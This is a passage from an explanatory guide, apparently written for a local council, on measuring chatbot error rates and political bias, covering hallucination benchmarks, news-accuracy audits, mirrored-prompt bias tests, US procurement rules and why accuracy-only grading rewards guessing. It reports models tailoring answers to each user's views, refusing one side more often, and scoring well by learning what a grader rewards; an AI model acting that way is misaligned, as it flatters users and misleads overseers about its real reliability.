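The settlement was a five-year assurance of voluntary compliance, and no court ruled on the dispute. In announcing it, the attorney general said that Pieces had agreed to disclose the accuracy of its products correctly. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing", that it stood by its hallucination rate and that it thought the announcement misrepresented the agreement.

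To show that the rate of severe hallucinations is below 1 in 100,000, checkers would need to read 3 ÷ 0.00001, or about 300,000, summaries and find none. If they found one, they would need to read about 474,000 in total. Pieces had enough summaries, as Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had recently announced its 5.4 millionth. But if a clinician took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or about fifteen people working full-time for a year.

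A company could instead use software to pick out suspicious summaries and have clinicians read only those. It would then need to know how many severe errors the software missed, because if the software missed half, the true rate would be double the measured one. If clinicians read 10,000 of the summaries the software passed and found no severe errors, that would rule out only rates above 0.03%, 30 times the advertised rate. The company could also plant known errors and count how many the software caught, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

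The phrase "1 in 100,000" also needs a unit. 5.4 million summaries would contain 54 severe errors if the rate were one per 100,000 summaries, but 1,080 if it were one per 100,000 statements and each summary had 20 statements. A hospital that read the advertisement had to know which unit was meant, and what counted as severe, to learn anything about its patients from the figure.

A small company can make a much more modest claim than 1 in 100,000, and a customer could rely on it. If clinicians read 3,000 summaries and find no severe errors, the company can say so and add that the true rate of severe errors is probably below 0.1%.

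### Recall without search

A council that can't afford a large test may hope to rely on one that someone else has published. One such test is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. It measures a model's factual recall without documents or a search tool. At its launch in November 2025, it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and taxation. Software generated the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out the easy ones, so that only an expert would be likely to know the answers. The model's instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

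The marker sorts the answers into four groups: correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstentions (a). A partially correct answer is accurate but not detailed enough, such as "25" when the question calls for one decimal place and the answer is 24.8. Artificial Analysis then calculates three figures:

- accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)
- index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

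The index, which the company now calls the net score, gives one point for a correct answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention. It runs from −100 to 100.

On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the top model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Out of every 100 questions it gets 79 right, so it must get about 12 wrong to end up with 67. The other nine are abstentions or partial answers. Its errors then look very different depending on the denominator:

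| What the 12 errors are a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 12 ÷ 100 | 12% |
| Questions it tried to answer, if the other nine are all abstentions | 12 ÷ 91 | 13% |
| Questions it did not get right (the hallucination rate) | 12 ÷ 21 | 57% |

Because the published scores are rounded, the last figure could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. It means that when the model doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more often than it abstains or answers partially, not that more than half of its answers are false.

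A model with a lower hallucination rate can therefore give more wrong answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model that Artificial Analysis tested in 2025, had a hallucination rate of only 26%. But its accuracy was 16%, so it got about 22 questions in 100 wrong, compared with 12 for Fable 5.2 on a harder set. The lowest hallucination rate on the current test is 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. A buyer needs both figures, because the hallucination rate shows how a model behaves when it doesn't know something and the accuracy shows how often that happens.

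The net score combines them, but it treats a wrong answer as exactly as harmful as a right answer is helpful. An imaginary model that gets 60 questions right and 2 wrong, and abstains from the rest, would have a net score of 58, below Fable 5.2's 67. If each wrong answer instead subtracts five points, as might be reasonable for eviction advice, the imaginary model scores 50 and Fable 5.2 scores 19. A provider can redo this calculation with its own penalty, as long as the publisher gives the number of wrong answers or enough figures to work it out.

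When this test launched, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which means that the rest gave more wrong answers than right ones. The best score has since risen to 67, even though version 1.1, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores. There is little sign that developers have trained their models on the published questions. According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis released 600 of the original 6,000 questions and kept the rest private. When it launched version 1.1, the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

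None of these percentages is the error rate ordinary users see. The questions are much harder than most of what people ask, which raises the error rate, and the instruction to abstain when unsure probably lowers it. The test is most useful for choosing between models, particularly within one subject, because the best model for law may not be the best for health. It doesn't measure how often an assistant will misread the council's own web pages.

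### Answers from documents

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) is more relevant to an assistant that works from documents. It has four tests. In the grounding test, the model has to answer from text supplied with the question. In the search test, it looks for the answer on the web, and every model gets the same search tool so that none benefits from a better search engine. The other two tests cover trivia without search and questions about images.

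Many of the search questions require the model to find several facts in turn. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three boxers, identified only by their opponents, nationalities and Olympic appearances. A model that gets only one boxer wrong still gets the whole answer wrong, so this test is harsher than scoring each claim separately.

At the launch in December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the 15 models with a combined score of 68.8%. Compared with its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, its error rate was 55% lower on the search test and 35% lower on trivia without search. These results are a year old and Google has since released Gemini 4, so they shouldn't be quoted as the current state of the art. Google designed the test and owns Kaggle, which runs the public leaderboard and keeps the private half of the questions. Other developers can, however, try the 3,513 public questions themselves.

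The combined score averages all four tests, and models generally did worst on images. A council that wants an assistant for housing questions doesn't need a model that can identify what is in a picture, so it should look up the separate grounding and search scores. Even a perfect grounding score would show only that a model's answers follow the text it receives, including any mistakes in that text.

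The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organisation, has built a benchmark much closer to the council's problem. CitizenQuery-UK compares models' answers about public services with the government's website, gov.uk. The ODI found that the quality of answers varied greatly for every model, with a "long tail" of bad ones. When researchers gave the models examples to follow, the answers became shorter and less accurate. A deployer that puts sample answers into its assistant's instructions to make it brief therefore has to test the assistant with those instructions in place, because the developer's figures are for the model without them.

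### Audits by journalists and fact-checkers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union carried out with the BBC, is one of the largest audits of finished products. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries collected answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They shared a set of 30 questions drawn from audiences' actual searches, and some added their own. Then 271 journalists marked more than 3,000 of the answers without knowing which assistant had written which.

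Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the reader. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, and included links that did not support the claim and answers with no links at all. Accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and 14% lacked important context. Several answers named Francis as pope more than a month after he died, and one of them also gave the date of his death.

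About 20% of the answers were false, although people often quote the 45% as if it were that share. Gemini also raises the 45% considerably, because it had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing, while the other three averaged about 34%. All four had similar accuracy, with error rates from 18% to 22%.

The choice of questions mattered at least as much as the choice of assistant. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The broadcasters did not choose questions to trick the assistants, but news changes quickly, and the error rate for settled facts would have been lower. The broadcasters also gave the assistants help that ordinary users do not get, by telling them to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible and lifting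 the technical blocks that normally keep some assistants from accessing it.

The markers worked for organisations that want tighter rules for AI companies, so the safeguards deserve scrutiny. The project hid the assistants' names, gave all the journalists the same briefing and examples, and had other staff check every significant issue for evidence. Those checks were better suited to removing an unfair mark than to finding an error that a journalist had missed. The project's account of the safeguards includes no statistic for agreement between markers, so it is hard to say how consistently journalists in, say, Lithuania and Portugal applied the label "significant".

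The BBC had run a similar test on answers from December 2024, and the report compares the BBC's own results in the two rounds. The share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. The 95% interval for that 14-point fall runs from about 6 to 22 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31% to 25%, but the interval for that change runs from a 13-point fall to a slight rise, so the BBC's figures don't establish whether accuracy improved.

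Other things also changed between the rounds. The first used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones, which may have made the improvement look smaller than it was. But the second round also had fewer questions about developing stories, which made that round easier.

The products have changed since the test. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o at the time and on a basic version of GPT-5 by October 2025, when the report came out. Gemini's free version ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google has since reached Gemini 4. Microsoft and Perplexity did not specify a model. The figures of 45%, 31% and 20% apply to the free assistants of mid-2025, and it would be wrong to give them as error rates for today's versions.

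The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No second international round seems to have appeared, and the EBU was still quoting the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). One reason may be that a journalist could need several hours to check a single answer.

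Other groups have tested newer models, and their results seem to conflict. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions over two weeks in February 2026, based on BBC stories published the same day. The best chatbots got more than 90% right when they could choose from a list of answers, even when the events were only hours old. Without the list, their scores fell by 11–13%. The lower scores are the relevant ones because real users don't supply a list of possible answers.

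In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a much worse result. Forum AI had asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The article also reported that 90% of those answers failed, but that figure combines accuracy with bias and choice of sources.

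Two tests of chatbots came out within days of each other in August 2026. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, including some about wars and royal quarrels. Several models gave misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published a correction. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, describes how the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

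These findings are compatible, because a chatbot can do well on a false story that reporters have already exposed and badly on an image that appeared that morning. Full Fact asked about known fakes, so its test is good at finding failures but doesn't measure the error rate in everyday use. NPR's result also shows that two products from the same company can perform differently, so a figure for Google's chatbot shouldn't be applied to Google's search summaries.

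Full Fact has also begun a regular benchmark that a council could learn from. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but the models sometimes gave outdated rules as current or described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. A few answers also changed from one day to the next, which a test that asks each question once would miss. Ten weeks of answers to only 22 questions provide a lot of evidence about the subjects covered, but little about any others.

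### What a published figure has to state

Nobody can interpret an error rate without knowing how the provider arrived at it. At a minimum, the provider has to publish:

- the questions: how many, on what subjects, where they came from and whether they were deliberately hard
- the date on which it collected the answers
- the product and model version, with its settings and whether it could search
- the definition of an error, including the unit, the denominator, what counts as serious and how the provider marked the answers
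- the 95% interval

The list should include settings because they change the score. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67 at its maximum effort setting and 64 at a lower one. If a provider tests the model at maximum effort but offers users a lower setting, the published figure doesn't describe the service they receive.

The council could report its first result like this: "In November 2026 we checked 1,000 answers, chosen at random from those our assistant gave residents in October. Two benefits officers marked them against the council's rules. We found mistakes in 30 answers, or 3% (95% interval 2.1% to 4.3%). Three answers could have led someone to lose money, housing or a legal right (0.3%; interval 0.1% to 0.9%)." Below that, it would name the model version and settings, and link to the marking rules and as many of the questions as it could publish without identifying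 anyone. It should keep some questions unpublished for the next test, so that nobody can tune the assistant to them.

The council should also give the figure an expiry date no later than April, when tax rates change. The supplier may replace the model sooner, so the contract should require enough notice for staff to repeat the test before residents use the new model.

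## Testing answers for bias

Suppose Eastmere is about to vote on replacing its old bridge, and residents ask the council's assistant about it. Staff check the answers and find 97% correct. They would get the same figure if every answer left out the engineers' finding that the bridge is sound. The broadcasters' audit of news answers did count missing context as a fault, but a count of omissions doesn't show whether they favour one side. To find that out, the council has to compare the answers with each other or with an outside standard.

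### Slant without false statements

Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, call this slant communication bias. They define it as the expression, amplification and systematic favouring of certain social, cultural or political perspectives in a model's output, which can affect what users believe. A model can show this bias in the facts it includes and in claims that are neither plainly true nor plainly false, such as calling a repair bill "worrying".

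Data bias, meaning skewed or unrepresentative training text, is only one possible cause of communication bias, so a developer could balance its training text and still have a slanted chatbot. The later training that stops a model from producing toxic content can accidentally add a slant, and a company can also add one deliberately. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes the effect of communication bias worse.

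Kuenzler and Schmid cite research in which commercial models adapted their answers to the user, or to a persona in the prompt. The assistant might praise a new bridge to a resident who wants one, and praise the old bridge to her neighbour who doesn't. Across the town its answers would favour neither side, but both women would become surer of their existing views. Kuenzler and Schmid fear that this will create echo chambers and polarise society. Whether they are right depends largely on what else people read, but a provider can at least test whether a model adapts its answers in this way.

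EU law hardly requires testing answers for bias. The AI Act's rules on biased training data apply to high-risk systems and concern bias that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms and search engines assess risks to civic debate, but it covers a language model only if it is built into one of them. Kuenzler and Schmid point out that lawmakers wrote neither law with the idea that a chatbot might change how people vote. They also want competition policy to help, because bias does more damage when a few companies answer everybody's questions.

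### How a mirrored-prompt test works

The most common test asks for the same thing from opposing sides and compares the answers. The council could run one like this:

1. List the topics on which residents disagree, using the assistant's logs. Many local disputes aren't between left and right.
2. Write two prompts for each topic that differ only in the side the asker takes. If one of them is ruder or vaguer than the other, the pair tests manners as well as bias.
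3. Put each prompt to the assistant several times, always in a new conversation, so that one answer can't influence the next.
4. Have people from both sides mark the answers against written rules.
5. Count refusals separately for each side, and compare the space, evidence and caveats that each view gets.

Testers need to count refusals separately because each one can look like reasonable caution. If the assistant declines 12 of 100 requests to argue for a new bridge but only 2 of 100 to argue for the old one, it is helping the old bridge's campaign. Testers can measure the space given to each side by counting words, but they also have to judge the quality of the arguments, because three paragraphs of weak arguments may help a reader less than one good sentence.

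The council can run the same check across languages. One translator puts the question into Polish, a second translates it back into English to confirm that the meaning is unchanged, and markers compare the facts in the English and Polish answers. Some differences are legitimate. For example, an answer in Polish about the vote might mention the rules for foreign residents. It would be harder to justify leaving the engineers' report out of only the Polish answer.

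### One pair, two scores

One resident writes, "I want a new bridge. What should I know before the vote?" Another asks the same question but begins, "I want to keep the old bridge." The council has listed six relevant facts in advance. The repair bill, the winter closures and the drivers' complaints favour a new bridge. The engineers' finding, the cost of a new bridge and the two years the work would take favour the old one.

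Assistant A gives each resident only the three facts that support her own view. Assistant B gives both residents the same answer, with one of the three facts in favour of a new bridge and all three in favour of the old one.

One reasonable definition of balance is equal help, which means that each resident gets equal support for her view. It is scored as the smaller number of supporting facts divided by the larger. Another definition is exposure to the other side, scored as the share of opposing facts that the two residents receive.

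| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting facts for the resident who wants a new bridge | 3 | 1 |
| Supporting facts for the resident who wants the old one | 3 | 3 |
| **Equal help** | 3 ÷ 3 = 100% | 1 ÷ 3 = 33% |
| Opposing facts for the resident who wants a new bridge | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Opposing facts for the resident who wants the old one | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| **Exposure to the other side** | 0 ÷ 6 = 0% | 4 ÷ 6 = 67% |

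Assistant A tells people what they want to hear. It would get a perfect score on a test that measured only equal help, because it is perfectly balanced by that definition, but it is useless by the other definition.

An answer that gave both residents all six facts would score 100% on both measures. The council should want that here, because the residents asked for information. If they had each asked for a letter to the local paper arguing their case, a letter that spent half its length on the opposing case would be poor, and the fairer standard would be to help both residents equally. Neither score reflects how strong the facts are. If the cost of a new bridge outweighs everything else, giving three facts for each side may mislead the residents.

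Suppose the council then tests 200 pairs and the markers find 60 of them unequal, 40 in favour of a new bridge and 20 in favour of the old one. If the assistant had no slant, each unequal pair would be equally likely to favour either side, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 70 tests. A split of 31 to 29 would suggest that the assistant is inconsistent rather than slanted. The council should therefore publish how many unequal pairs favoured each side, as well as the total.

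### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, drawn from American party platforms and cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic had five versions: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal, and emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal prompt contained the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one described the country as being invaded.

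A version of GPT-5 graded the answers on five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to discuss politics without good reason

Scores ran from 0 to 1, and lower was better. The rules were so strict that even OpenAI's own reference answers did not score zero. The worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted prompts produced little bias, and charged prompts produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

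OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show any sign of political bias, but that total includes recipes, computer code and everything else people ask for. If, for illustration, 1% of the answers concerned politics, up to 1% of those political answers could be biased. OpenAI also left out answers that draw on web search, where the choice of sources could add bias, and tested in detail only in American English. It said early results suggested that the same kinds of bias occur in other regions.

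Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) followed in November, with 1,350 mirrored pairs on 150 topics. The tasks included persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses. The even-handedness measure is close to equal help, since a model loses marks if it defends one position in three full paragraphs and the other in bullet points. Separate measures recorded how often a model acknowledged opposing views and how often it refused.

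| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for even-handedness, at 97%, and GPT-5 scored 89%. Anthropic treats the top four models as about equal. As with the two bridge assistants, models can score similarly on one measure and differently on another. Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views almost as often as Grok 4 did but scored 30 points lower for even-handedness.

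The comparison between companies is less reliable than the table makes it look. Anthropic tested its own models with its chatbot's standing instructions, which tell Claude to be balanced, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. It says such instructions can appreciably change the results. The test also covered mainly American politics and only the first answer in a conversation, so it would not detect a model drifting towards the user's opinion over ten exchanges. The scores are for the models of late 2025.

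### When a developer's own model does the marking

In both studies the grader was also one of the models under test. Claude scored Gemini and Grok slightly above itself, so the grader did not simply favour its own maker. A less obvious danger is that the grader has learned the same idea of balance as the model it grades. If training has taught both that a certain argument isn't worth mentioning, the grader won't mark the answer down for leaving it out.

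Anthropic checked for this by having other models regrade a subsample. On even-handedness, GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs. But most pairs pass, so the two graders would often agree by chance. If both passed about 90% of the subsample, roughly the six models' average score, then kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.56. That is respectable but much less impressive than 92% agreement.

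Human graders agreed on only 85% of pairs in a similar exercise, and Anthropic concludes that models are more consistent. They are, but models from different companies have learned from much of the same text and may share blind spots. A test of political balance ought to record when two people disagree because one is a conservative and the other a liberal.

Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. More users trusted the answers when the prompt asked the model to be neutral. Perceived slant doesn't prove bias, because an accurate answer can look slanted to someone who dislikes the facts, but when members of both parties see the same slant, a developer can't attribute it to partisan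 readers.

A grader's scores also become less informative once the developer trains models against it. OpenAI says it built its evaluation to train models as well as test them, so later scores may improve partly because the models have learned to give answers that the grader scores highly. The best safeguard is for someone other than the developer to grade the answers, using new prompts. Anthropic has made that easier by releasing its prompts and grader instructions, while OpenAI's post includes only a simplified version of its instructions. A council that receives a supplier's bias score should ask who graded the answers and have residents from both sides regrade a sample.

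### Chatbots as voting advisers

Another approach compares a chatbot's advice with parties' actual positions. The Dutch data-protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), did this before the national election of 29 October 2025. Its *AP warns* (2025) describes how it compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established websites that match voters to parties. According to Particle.news' *Dutch Regulator Warns Voters Off AI Chatbots*, the four were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot, and the testers gave them simulated voters whose views fitted particular parties. If a voter's answers match the Christian Democrats' programme, for example, the chatbot should name the Christian Democrats.

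The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) found that in more than 56% of cases, chatbots' top recommendation was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of the left. For one chatbot the share was above 80%. Four other parties barely appeared and four more were practically invisible, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. If the testers had used equal numbers of voters for each of these ten parties, the two favourites should have come top in about 20% of cases.

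An ordinary left–right test could miss this bias. One of the two favoured parties is on the far right and the other is on the left, so a chatbot that sent everyone to one or the other might look centrist on average. The AP did not think that anyone had done it deliberately. TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog* reports that the AP attributed the shortcomings to the way chatbots operate. Perhaps the two parties appear most often in text about Dutch politics.

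The voting websites are a reasonable standard for comparison, but they are not neutral, because their editors choose the statements and decide how to weight them. A mismatch of one place in the ranking would therefore prove little. Editorial choices are much less likely to explain why a party almost never appears, even for a voter whose views match its own.

The AP urged voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice (Dutch News, *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns*, 2025). Van der Burgt, who discussed the test with Euronews (2025), wanted chatbots to decline such requests, as they already do when people ask how to make weapons. Researchers also told Euronews that giving voting advice might make a chatbot a high-risk system under the AI Act, although the rules for those systems don't apply yet.

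A chatbot that followed this recommendation by simply refusing to answer would lose marks in both American tests, which count refusals as a fault. It could instead decline to name a party, set out what each one proposes on the issues the voter cares about, and link to a voting website. A tester would then need to check that the summaries don't favour any party.

Researchers in Denmark found a problem similar to the one in the Dutch campaign. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave several models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, a candidate test that a Danish news outlet had created for the 2022 election. The models scored as centrist or left of centre, and all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for.

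### Neutrality as a condition of US government contracts

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Trump, 2025), a July executive order, requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" covers truthfulness and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids models to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and developers to build in partisan judgements on purpose unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The rule is therefore partly about openness, since a slant may be acceptable if the vendor discloses it.

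The White House memo of December 2025 put this into practice. Agencies must ask every vendor for at least four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model, system or data, which often includes training, risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

For riskier uses, such as a chatbot for the public, an agency can also ask for the standing instructions given to the model, the kinds of output that filters block, and any changes made to comply with foreign law. It can request the methods and results of bias tests, including mirrored prompts on political topics and, in some cases, comparisons across languages. Under the memo, agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract.

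Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and their requirements differ. In May the Energy Department turned the White House memo into a contract clause with its own, more symmetrical definition. By default, a system must not systematically favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint. Contractors must test for bias, with mirrored prompts where feasible, and recheck their compliance every year. If they fail to fix a problem in time, the department can withhold payment.

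The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, revised its proposed AI clause between March and June. The March draft required only "commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality and named diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a forbidden dogma, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The June draft dropped the mention of DEI but required contractors to ensure neutrality, not just make efforts toward it. It also let the government test models unannounced, against benchmarks it did not have to reveal in advance. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with serious objections to the draft, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

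The final clause is milder. It asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity and mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, but formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so the wording may change again.

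The Pentagon stayed closer to the original. On 20 October it issued template contract language and reminded its buyers that the White House directives are mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The White House memo expires in December 2027 unless the administration extends it.

The case for these rules starts with the government's role as a customer. In the order, the White House accepts that it should hesitate to regulate private models but argues that it has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. One of its examples is effectively a mirrored prompt, in which a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for people of other races. Civil servants who use a slanted model to draft letters or summarise evidence could spread the slant without noticing. The documents required by the rules also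 give agencies evidence that few ordinary customers could obtain.

Critics object that the government then decides what counts as neutral. The order calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies, singling out a view associated with one side of American politics. A vendor might satisfy an official by replacing one slant with its opposite. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing for bias but said in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause left less room for political abuse than the drafts, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

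The objection is strongest against secret benchmarks and vague terms, and weakest against disclosure. A vendor facing a hidden test of "ideological content" can only guess what the official in charge dislikes. But an agency that receives a vendor's mirrored prompts and results can spot a model that refuses one side six times as often as the other without first defining neutrality.

The council would face the same suspicion if its leaders had already publicly supported a new bridge. It could ask both campaigns to agree on the prompts and the six facts before anyone sees the assistant's answers, and then publish the prompts, facts and answers. If the campaigns can't agree on the facts, the council can publish both lists and score the answers against each.

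## Reducing errors and declining to answer when unsure

About 3% of the council assistant's answers are wrong. The council can prevent some of these errors, for instance by giving the assistant better documents. It can also have the assistant abstain, or decline to answer, when an error is likely. Most language models abstain too rarely. A statistical explanation of why they guess also suggests how to score them so that they guess less.

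### Why models state falsehoods

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model that can't distinguish valid statements from false ones will generate false statements. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

The proof uses the model as a true-or-false test. Take a set of plausible statements, of which |V| are valid and |E| are false. Half of the test consists of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half consists of false ones picked at random. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1 ÷ |E|, that counts as labelling it valid, and anything lower counts as labelling it false. The share of statements it mislabels sets a minimum for how often it will generate false ones:

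rate of false statements ≥ 2 × mislabelling rate − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and their actual share of the training text. Ordinary training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

Suppose a model has learned nothing about a certain woman's birthday. There are 365 possible statements, one valid and 364 false. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so it labels every date false. It mislabels only the real date, but valid statements make up half the test, so the mislabelling rate is 50%. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The minimum error rate is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a date picked at random would be wrong.

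The result holds even if the training text contains no errors. It also predicts which errors to expect. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model mislabels few misspellings and the minimum error rate is close to zero. The minimum is higher for birthdays because they follow no pattern.

For facts like birthdays, the researchers prove a more specific result. If N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, then with at least 99% probability:

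hallucination rate ≥ share of examples whose fact appears only once − 2 ÷ |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

If 20% of birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has finished only its first stage of training should get about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion examples, two correction terms lower this estimate by only about one percentage point. The idea comes from Alan Turing's method of estimating what a sample has missed. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that her next sighting will be of a new species. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once suggests how many facts the training text left out. Capital cities appear often, and models rarely get them wrong.

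This doesn't explain every hallucination. Books and articles usually appear many times in training text, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does.

The proof also does not show that hallucination is inevitable. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would predict ordinary text so badly that δ would be large. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, but that models can decline to answer those questions.

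### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but developers usually judge the result with tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or no answer. An earlier version of the research, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), compares these tests to an exam that doesn't take marks off for wrong answers. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average and a blank earns zero, so a student should always guess. Only one of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave little.

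On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, even though it made nearly four times as many errors.

The remedy is to take off points for errors. Choose a confidence threshold t, and give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for an error. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its average score is:

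p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So answering beats abstaining only when p is greater than t.

If the threshold t is 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. An answer with a 90% chance scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 on average, so the model should answer. The net score on AA-Omniscience subtracts one point per error, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. A five-point penalty corresponds to a threshold of 83%.

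### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalizing errors is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the scoring rule, an approach they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Developers can convert existing tests to this format instead of adding another test for hallucination.

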